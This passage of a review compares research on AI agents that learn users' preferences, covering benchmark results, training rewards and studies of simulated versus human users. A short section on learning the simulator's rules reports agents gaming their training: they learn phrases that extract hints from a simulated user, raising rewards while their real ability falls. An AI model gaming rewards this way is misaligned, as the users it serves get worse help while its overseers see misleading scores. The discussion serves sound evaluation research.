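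| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.38 |

In shopping, triggered preferences have by far the lowest scores, between 0.09 and 0.23. The simulated shopper's lapses explain only a small part of this, since it revealed the preference in 78% of the cases where the agent mentioned the right detail. The scores are more likely low because agents seldom mentioned that detail. A shopping agent has to bring up one particular pack size or colour from an enormous catalogue, with nothing to suggest that it matters. The 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences, so a few purchases account for the differences between agents.

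*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for all models in both domains, but its travel scores don't support this. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on unattainable preferences, and the two GPT models did about equally badly on both kinds. In travel, triggered preferences are probably easier to satisfy because an agent can find the right option through the traveller's other preferences, and unattainable ones are probably harder because of the decoys.

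Scores for flexible preferences overstate how often agents satisfy them, because an agent in the travel tasks receives between 0.3 and 0.7 for each one it misses. If this partial credit averages 0.5, GPT-4.1's score of 0.78 means that it satisfied only about 56% of flexible preferences, a lower share than for preferences that the simulated user reveals when asked.

A high score on preferences revealed when asked doesn't prove that the agent asked, either. DeepSeek-V3.2 bought a product without sending the shopper a single message in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, yet its purchases satisfied 71% of these preferences overall. Many products may have the desired features anyway, and the language model that judges the purchases is told to accept near matches, such as a similar shade of black. *ACCORD* does not report what share of preferences agents elicited, or how an agent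 that asked nothing would score. Its conclusion that models handle unstated preferences well therefore holds for the purchases but not necessarily for the conversations.

### The apparent clash with UserBench

Qian and colleagues concluded from UserBench that agents struggle to uncover what users want. *ACCORD*, which uses trips adapted from the same benchmark, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about unstated preferences. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring.

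Suppose an agent books the traveller to San Francisco on a direct United flight with a $180 business-class upgrade. The flight is direct and the upgrade is within the $200 fallback, but the traveller wanted to avoid United, so the flight satisfies two of three preferences and scores 0.67. The agent also books a $350 hotel room with a washer and dryer but no king-size bed. The price is within the traveller's $400 fallback, so the hotel scores (0.7 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.9. The trip scores 0.78 overall, close to Claude's average. Under UserBench's all-or-nothing rule, both bookings would be wrong and the trip would score 0.

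The perfect outcome rates can be roughly compared with UserBench's results on its stricter terms. UserBench's trips have about 2.5 bookings each. If the adapted trips are similar, and an agent is equally likely to get each booking completely right, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a little over half of its bookings completely right, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 about a third. GPT-4o's rate in UserBench was 36%. By this estimate, two of the newer agents did about as well as the best agent in UserBench, although they had only one right option to find instead of three.

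Newer models are therefore not the main reason for the higher scores. In Qian and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B chose a correct option for only 21% of bookings, but the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 66% of the preferences that *ACCORD*'s travellers reveal when asked.

The simulated traveller in *ACCORD* also states a preference plainly when asked about it, instead of hinting at it as in UserBench, and the agent gets up to 50 actions, such as searches, on top of its 20 turns of conversation. These rules probably helped agents somewhat, but agents used little of the extra allowance. GPT-5.1 sent the traveller an average of two messages per completed trip, and Claude sent between four and five.

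Both sets of results are consistent with an agent that books something close to what the traveller wants but misses one or two preferences. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which preferences it misses, since a traveller may not mind the smaller bed but may refuse to board the flight.

### Preferences recorded in the user's past

In all the tests described so far, the agent meets the user for the first time. An assistant on someone's phone could look up much of what it needs, and asking the user for that information would only annoy them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell what to look up from what to ask. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, which belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done, such as restaurant bookings, payments and workouts, and can ask a simulated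 Jordan questions.

In one request, Jordan asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent should infer the restaurant from the log, which shows where Jordan usually goes, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests because they depend on the occasion. Human reviewers checked which source could supply each missing detail. Where possible, they also made sure that if the agent could only learn a detail by asking, the right answer differed from the app's default value.

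Ning and colleagues score the required actions, such as making a reservation, separately from the choices that depend on the user. They also measure the agent's questions in two ways. *Recall* is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. *Precision* is the share of its requests for information that sought a new ask-only detail, as opposed to something already in the log, irrelevant or asked before. Success means meeting every criterion in the task:

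| Agent | Success | Required actions | Inferable choices | Ask-only choices | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
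| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

These current models usually carried out the visible task but often got the user's choices wrong, which supports a version of the common claim about agents. Claude Opus 5's drop from 91.6% to 47.7% again partly reflects all-or-nothing scoring across about five criteria per task.

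Agents asked Jordan for very little, although more than half of the tasks contain something only Jordan knows. Even Claude Opus 5 contacted Jordan only about once every three tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash once every twelve. Between a quarter and two-fifths of what agents requested was unnecessary.

Agents also got some ask-only choices right without asking. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of these choices right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many correct choices were lucky or sensible guesses. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognised what it didn't know.

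Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B to find out why the agents did not ask. Sometimes the agent never treated the missing detail as a decision. For example, one agent that was asked to book a round trip but given no dates kept the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the gap and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often raised the possibility of asking in its written reasoning before guessing.

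Agents asked more questions when something visibly went wrong. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent did better on ask-only choices in those tasks. However, 13 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. Agents also need to ask more questions when they encounter the unattainable preferences in *ACCORD*.

Seeing more of the user's history helped Qwen3.8-27B avoid needless questions, but it also stopped asking some that it needed to ask. Its score on inferable choices rose from 35% with no events from the log to 63% with the 50 most relevant. But its recall fell from 33.6% with less history to 21.2% with the full log.

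Agents can identify many of the gaps if they have to look for them. When Ning and colleagues added a step before each task in which the agent had to list and ask about anything it couldn't determine from the log, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were now unnecessary.

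### Preferences that matter only later

An assistant that serves the same person for months might ask a question today because the answer will be useful next week. The answer helps only with later tasks, which the assistant can't yet see.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, built ATRBench to test whether agents ask about preferences they will need later. Its 20 invented users have 284 standing rules in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Each user has about 28 everyday sessions, in which the agent helps with other matters and may ask about anything. The user reveals a rule only when a question matches it, and deflects other questions. After these sessions, the user goes offline and the agent has to make one decision for each rule, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event. A program checks the agent's first relevant action, because the user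 isn't there to correct a mistake.

Wu and colleagues ran eight agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under four conditions. The table gives the range across the eight:

| Condition | Later decisions correct | Questions about rules per session | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice about asking | 15.0–23.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Told that it may ask about standing rules | 13.3–32.0% | 0–0.80 | 0–13.3% |
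| Told to ask in every session | 18.2–32.1% | 0.09–1.01 | 1.8–15.6% |
| Given the relevant rule | 82.5–96.7% | None needed | Not applicable |

Agents that knew the rule nearly always acted on it, so the difficulty was discovering it. Allowing agents to ask questions changed little for most of them. Six of the eight asked at most 0.14 questions about rules per session, or about one every seven sessions. Only the two Gemini models asked regularly.

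When Wu and colleagues told eight agents to ask questions in every session, seven did, but none of the eight found more than 16% of the rules. Only 6% to 10% of the questions from those seven matched a rule, so getting agents to ask did not ensure that they asked about the rules.

The low scores without advice, 15% to 24%, are partly due to the test's design. The designers chose rules that go against what a helpful agent would normally do, and kept only decisions that an agent without the rule usually got wrong. The scores therefore don't estimate how often agents correctly guess a real person's preferences. Agents that were given the rule scored 62 to 77 percentage points higher, but this gap would probably be smaller if the rules were more ordinary.

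The share of rules found also depends on which preferences the designers wrote down. Each user has about 14 rules, whereas a real person has opinions on far more subjects. An assistant that books travel could sensibly ask about aisle or window seats, and most people could answer, but the question counts as a miss if the user has no rule about seats. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure partly reflects each agent's assumptions about which preferences are worth asking about. The everyday sessions gave agents some hints about what to ask, since 72% of the rules concerned a type of action that came up in at least one session. For the other 28%, the agent would have had to raise the subject without such a hint.

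## Attempts to improve agents by prompting and training

If agents miss the preferred option only because they don't ask about it, prompting them to ask or training them with rewards for asking should fix the problem. If they ask more and still choose no better, the cause must lie elsewhere, such as in what they ask or how they use the answers. Researchers have tried both prompting and training, and training has produced much larger gains, although its effect on the choice of the preferred option is hard to isolate.

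### A prompt about uncertainty

The second prompt that *ACCORD* tested, UncReAct, requires the agent to declare at every step whether it is unsure about any preference that matters for its next action. If it is unsure, it must message the user and may not search or book in that step. Otherwise, it must act in the shop or the travel database and may not send a message.

Each cell below gives the result with ReAct, the standard prompt, and then with UncReAct. The task score is the average outcome score with uncompleted tasks counted as 0, and the message counts cover completed tasks only:

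| Agent | Shopping: completed | Task score | Messages | Travel: completed | Task score | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% / 93% | 0.711 / 0.715 | 2.2 / 3.8 | 100% / 99% | 0.810 / 0.816 | 4.5 / 7.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% / 97% | 0.665 / 0.693 | 3.2 / 2.3 | 98% / 91% | 0.650 / 0.633 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.3% / 94.7% | 0.619 / 0.629 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 91% / 96% | 0.630 / 0.651 | 2.1 / 2.8 |
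| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% / 83% | 0.640 / 0.605 | 1.3 / 4.1 | 100% / 57% | 0.802 / 0.440 | 4.7 / 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% / 56% | 0.464 / 0.394 | 4.6 / 10.2 | 95.7% / 22.5% | 0.583 / 0.078 | 3.7 / 7.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B often used up their 20 turns asking questions and never made the booking. The other three agents changed little. With 100 tasks per domain, differences as small as Claude's 0.006 in travel could easily be due to chance.

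*ACCORD* concludes that the prompt generally didn't change how agents behave. That holds for the two GPT models, whose message counts changed by less than one, but Claude sent about 70% more messages in both domains. On the trips Claude completed, its scores stayed at 0.884 for preferences that the traveller reveals when asked and 0.614 for unattainable preferences. These results are the best evidence here that asking more is not enough. Claude's extra messages may have confirmed what it already knew or raised subjects on which the traveller had no view.

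DeepSeek-V3.2's shopping results are more favourable to asking questions. With UncReAct, its median number of messages rose from zero to three, and its score for preferences revealed when asked rose from 0.709 to 0.777 on the purchases it completed. It completed fewer purchases, so some of this rise may be due to harder tasks dropping out, but an agent that hardly asks probably does benefit from asking more.

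The prompt is also a poor fit for triggered preferences, which questions alone cannot bring out.

Prompting seems to help when the agent can work out what to ask about. That would explain why it raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate in iPrefBench, where the agent had the user's history, but led agents to discover few rules in ATRBench, where they had much less information.

### Rewarding useful questions

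In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its more successful attempts more likely. In *UserRL*, Qian and colleagues used this method to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in five of their eight environments: a story puzzle, a number puzzle, a persuasion task, a version of τ-bench and TravelGym.

Qian and colleagues first trained the models to imitate about 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. They then trained the models in conversations with Qwen3-32B as the user. They chose this open model because one training run needs roughly four million replies, which would be too expensive with a commercial model.

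In TravelGym, the agent earns 0.2 for a question that the simulator classes as being about one of the user's preferences, and 0.2 for a valid search. The final choice earns the same credit as in UserBench, up to 1.0 for the best option. The most successful method combined these rewards into a score for the whole conversation that favours early progress:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …, with γ = 0.8

Discounting later rewards penalises wasted turns. Suppose an agent asks a useful question, searches, and picks the best hotel, earning 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The plain sum is 1.4, and with a discount factor of 0.8 per turn the score is 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 1.0. If the agent opens with an irrelevant question and then does the same, the plain sum is still 1.4, but the discounted score falls to 0.8.

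The training program compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It can give every turn in a conversation equal credit, or give each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow it. Under the second rule, the irrelevant question in the example would still get 0.8, almost as much as the 1.0 for each useful turn. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for single turns cannot identify which ones really mattered. Equal credit combined with the discounted score worked best overall:

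| Agent | TravelGym | All eight environments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.141 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the plain sum | 0.446 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the discounted score | 0.509 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the plain sum | 0.505 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the discounted score | 0.573 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 0.364 | 0.445 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 0.347 | 0.470 |

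The trained 4B model beat GPT-4o at booking trips, but it is unclear what it learnt. Before training, it scored no higher than the 0.144 expected from picking options at random from the full lists, so it could have improved a lot just by learning to use the tools and give an answer for every part of the trip. The training rewarded questions, searches and choices together, and Qian and colleagues do not report what share of preferences the agents elicited before and after training.

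The TravelGym score also combines choices of the best option with choices of other correct ones. The 8B model's score of 0.573 means that the model chose a correct option for between 57% and 72% of the parts, and the best option for anywhere from 0% to 57%.

Nearly three-quarters of the 4B model's overall improvement came from TravelGym, which accounts for 471 of the 1,010 test tasks. The gains were smaller in the three environments that Qian and colleagues kept out of training. The model identified 25 of 41 hidden entities in a guessing game, up from 20, and answered 108 of 125 search questions, up from 107. Its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 in the third environment, the closest to preference elicitation, where the agent must clarify a vague request.

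The simulated user was GPT-4o in all these results, but Qwen3-32B during reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues take the results as evidence that the training transfers to a stronger user. However, the models had already been trained to imitate conversations with GPT-4o as the user, so the change wasn't to an entirely new user. In TravelGym, both users also followed the same rules about what to reveal.

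Five doctoral students in computer science then replaced GPT-4o as the user in the story puzzle and the guessing game. The agents scored higher with the students, and the 4B model's rate in the guessing game rose from 61% to 78%. The students gave small hints, whereas GPT-4o answered only yes, no or maybe. The agents evidently coped with human replies, but neither game involved choosing an option that suits the user's preferences.

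### Penalising burdensome questions

In TravelGym, the only penalty for an unnecessary question is a lost turn. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also penalized the agent for the effort a question demands of the user. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, to find the functions in a program that need changing to fix a bug, and to answer difficult research questions.

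A language model first reduced each request to something vague, cutting the coding requests from 194 words to 11 on average. GPT-5 Nano, which could see the full request, played the user and graded the agent's questions:

| Effort | What the question requires | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the full request | +0.05 in total if all the questions are of this kind |
| Medium | The request doesn't cover the point, and the user has to say so | −0.1 per question |
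| High | The user would have to investigate, for example by reading code | −0.5 per question |

The program adds these amounts to the task score. If an agent scores 0.7 on a coding task after two low-effort questions, it receives 0.75. If one of the questions is high-effort, it receives only 0.2. A separate reward covers preferences about the conversation, such as one question at a time or only multiple-choice questions.

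The penalties made the agent more selective. In preliminary tests without them, it asked 4.7 questions on average, and about half were good. With the penalties alone, it asked 0.8, and 90% were good. Adding the bonus raised the average to 1.1 and the share of good questions to 93%.

These are the main results for vague requests. "Low effort" is the share of conversations that demanded little of the user, and "preferences" is the share in which the agent followed the user's wishes about the conversation, counting only those in which it asked something:

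| Agent | Coding: task score | Low effort | Preferences | Research: correct | Low effort | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% | 18.2% | 37.6% | 64.8% |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% | 25.5% | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% | 26.6% | 47.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% | 22.5% | 43.2% | 71.4% |

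Training on task success alone improved the coding score as much as the full reward did, but made the agent worse at following preferences. Developers who reward only completed tasks may therefore get agents that do the work well but ignore how the user wants to be treated.

The experiments also help to explain why agents gain little from asking users questions. Being able to ask was of little use until the model had learnt which questions were worth asking. Before training, it did no better on vague requests when it could ask than when it couldn't. After training, it asked at least one question in every vague coding task, up from about half, but still rarely asked when the request was precise.

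The coding gains persisted when Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5 Nano with four other OpenAI models. The task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. The share of low-effort conversations varied more, from 75% to 89%, possibly because the model playing the user also graded the questions.

The trained agent also did better on eight new preferences, including ones for questions in Italian, without commas, or in the JSON data format. But these are formatting instructions, and the agent must have been told about them, because one version of the model followed the JSON preference almost every time early in training and could hardly have guessed it. The test therefore shows that the agent follows unfamiliar instructions better, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent can discover what a user wants.

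Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience for 300 sessions, covering 100 software bugs with each of three agents. The participants could see the full description of the bug and a correct fix, so they were acting out someone else's problem, much as a simulated user does:

| Agent | Average overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 3.45 | 70% |
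| Seed-OSS-36B, trained | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

People liked the trained agent better than the untrained one, even though it resolved hardly any more problems. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of them. This is evidence that training with a simulated user can benefit real people. The small gain in problems resolved is less surprising, because the agent had learnt to locate faulty functions but had not practised repairing them.

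The penalties worked less well with people than in the simulation. The trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to differences between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained that its questions were generic or excessive, or that it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

### Learning the simulator's rules

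An agent can raise its score by learning how a particular simulator discloses information, without getting better at understanding people. In TravelGym, for example, it could learn to work through a checklist of likely subjects one at a time. A human traveller might care about something that isn't on the list, or lose patience. Some of what the agent learns may still be useful with people, but a test with the same rules cannot show which parts.

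*LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, measured a version of this problem. It compared two agents trained with the same language model playing the user, but at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much the user's replies vary. The agent trained with the more predictable user, at a temperature of 0.1, had rewards that were higher and rose faster than those of the agent trained at 1.0, but its real ability at the tasks got worse.

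*LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking" and gives the example of an agent learning phrases that draw extra hints from the simulator. The comparison is good evidence that rising rewards can hide a decline in ability, though it doesn't show which habits caused the decline. The tasks also had checkable results and did not require the agent to choose among options a user would rank.

*LOGIGEN* recommends more varied simulators as a remedy. Another remedy is to train the simulator on text written by real people, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). That paper cites a precedent from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent that practised with an imitation of human players then coordinated with real ones. It also warns that when a language model scores the conversations, the assistant may learn to raise its scores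 without serving the user any better.

Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a user simulator, on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. They then used the *UserRL* method to train two Qwen3-8B agents, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with MIMESIS. They tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. Averaged over eight environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine.

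Another method tested uses the simulator's private reasoning to coach the agent. After a conversation, another model reads this reasoning and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the agent's original reply that look better given the note. When deployed, the agent sees only the conversation.

For TravelGym alone, these are the scores across the nine users, with the averages calculated from the published results:

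| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.056–0.080 |
| With GPT-5.5 as the user | 0.133 | 0.099–0.153 |
| With MIMESIS as the user | 0.138 | 0.117–0.161 |
| With MIMESIS and coaching | 0.174 | 0.168–0.180 |

Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user doubled the agent's average score. The agent improved with all nine users, so it had not merely adapted to GPT-5.5. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the more realistic user made little difference to the travel results, which rose with six users and fell with three. The coaching method helped with all nine.

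The highest of these scores is below the 0.20 expected from guessing among the options that aren't noise. The agents probably left many parts of the trips unanswered, so some of the improvement may come from completing more bookings. As in *UserRL*, the score doesn't distinguish the best option from other correct ones. All nine users were language models working within TravelGym, so the results don't show how the agents would do with a traveller who doesn't follow its rules.

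## Comparisons of simulated users with people

In nearly all the results so far, a language model played the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how much this matters by running τ-bench's 165 original tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and collected three conversations for each task, 495 in all. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

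Each participant read the customer's instruction beside a chat window, typed messages to the agent, and then answered a survey about the result and the conversation. GPT-5 graded how well participants had played their roles, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed, so the people in the comparison were probably more careful than typical participants. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 accepted 36, two of which were poor, and rejected six of the 40 good ones.

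### A score for simulator fidelity

Zhou and colleagues combine six components, each scored from 0 to 100, into an average called the User-Sim Index. Four of them compare how simulated and human customers behave in conversation, using simple counts such as the share of messages that contain a polite expression. If a count is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is:

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

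People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48, where 100 means identical counts. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth component compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the size of the difference at each level, and averaged the results. An average difference of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The sixth component measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

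Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gave an index of 92.7, which serves as the human standard. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The table also includes GPT-5.1, which plays the user in *ACCORD*, and GPT-4o, which plays the user in UserBench, though both follow different instructions there:

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
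| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall, but it includes habits such as using dashes, which hardly affect whether an agent can discover a preference. The human standard for survey answers also looks surprisingly high, given that the participants had separate conversations and answered on scales with only three to five points. It may come from averages in which individual differences cancelled out. If people had scored about the same as the simulators on survey answers, the human index would be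 about 89.

A simulator can also produce realistic success rates without resembling people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but the component of its index for the agent's success rate matched the human standard. That component probably matters more than the whole index for a benchmark that reports only success rates.

### Customers who are easier to serve

The agent earned a reward of 1 in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. That figure is the most extreme of 31 results, so the typical difference was smaller. The agent did worse with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

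They describe the general-purpose simulators as an "easy mode" for agents. In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and postcode in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. A human participant with the same task typed only a name and postcode, and was unsure when the agent asked which order it was. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight.

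When customers reveal information matters because many have fallback preferences. One wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but will exchange only the thermostat if no keyboard has clicky switches, a backlight and a full-size layout. If the customer explains all this in the first message, the agent has nothing to discover. If the customer mentions only the exchange, the agent has to report that the keyboard is unavailable and find out what to do instead. Across 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini, as the simulated customer, used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

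This evidence is indirect because Zhou and colleagues counted words and identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses), not preferences. Their results make it likely that simulated customers reveal preferences sooner than people do, but don't show how much sooner.

Simulated customers also pushed back less than people did. When the agent in an airline task pulled up the wrong reservation, the human participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to another request. It changed course or suggested an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

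Zhou and colleagues list this cooperativeness as one of the things that make the agent's work easier. It probably keeps conversations on track, but the agent also learns from objections that it has misunderstood what the customer wants. The simulated customer in τ-bench who approved the wrong lamp gave the agent no reason to keep looking. A customer who rarely objects can therefore make a preference harder to discover, even if most simulated customers raised the agent's success rate overall.

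Asking for more realistic behaviour did not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, the share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human figure. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

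### When the reward and the customer disagree

The participants' judgements often contradicted τ-bench's reward, which requires the final database to match one exact state. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Participants were therefore no more likely to report success when the reward was 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same for both rewards.

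Some of the 33% may not be real disagreements. Participants could answer that the task had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer had a reward of 1. In those cases, the customer didn't get what they wanted and the agent was right to refuse. The published figures don't show how many of the 33% are of this kind.

The disagreement over failures is more striking. The overall success rate implies that about 180 conversations had a reward of 0, and participants considered about 127 of them successful. This may be because a customer can be happy with more than one outcome. Someone who asks for the most expensive skateboard might be content with the second most expensive, but τ-bench gives no credit for it. Scoring against a fixed answer doesn't measure how much worse, if at all, another outcome would be for the customer.

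The participants may also have been mistaken. They could see the agent's messages and traces of its tool calls, but not the annotated solution. If the agent exchanged a lamp for the wrong model and reported success, a participant could easily have believed it. Their answers measure satisfaction at the end of the conversation, which might fall when the parcel arrives.

Faulty tasks are a third explanation. The 24 airline tasks with known problems would account for 72 of the 495 conversations. Even if all 72 had a reward of 0 and a satisfied participant, they would explain only a little over half of the 127 cases. The retail tasks have faults too, so the total could be higher, but faults probably don't explain the whole mismatch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that faulty tasks may affect the exact scores.

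For these reasons, an agent that earns the reward in 90% of retail tasks would not necessarily satisfy 90% of real customers. Asking a language model to judge satisfaction instead would introduce other errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

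### Different simulators and different people

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score considerably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference between two agents tested with different simulated customers may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

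Seshadri and colleagues then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% success rate with the simulated customer. The two rates differed more at individual levels of difficulty, by an average of 15.1 percentage points across the six levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with participants. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%.

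Part of this difference is probably chance, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest level probably includes some tasks that are a little easier than they seem. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but some tasks would probably have moved without it.

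Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty more reliably by averaging over all their simulators. GPT-4o's success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between their groups of human participants. By this measure, GPT-4o matched people's success rates nearly as well as another group of people would have, although its conversations were quite different from people's.

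The simulated customer matched some groups of people better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference from the simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
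| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

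The study can't establish whether dialect caused the gap, because every speaker of Standard American English in the analysis was White and every speaker of African American Vernacular English was Black. Still, a benchmark with a single simulated customer would have hidden the gap by giving one success rate for everyone.

### Why conversations with people fail

Lower success with people doesn't necessarily mean that agents serve them worse. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible:

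| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other causes | 8.9% | 2.2% |

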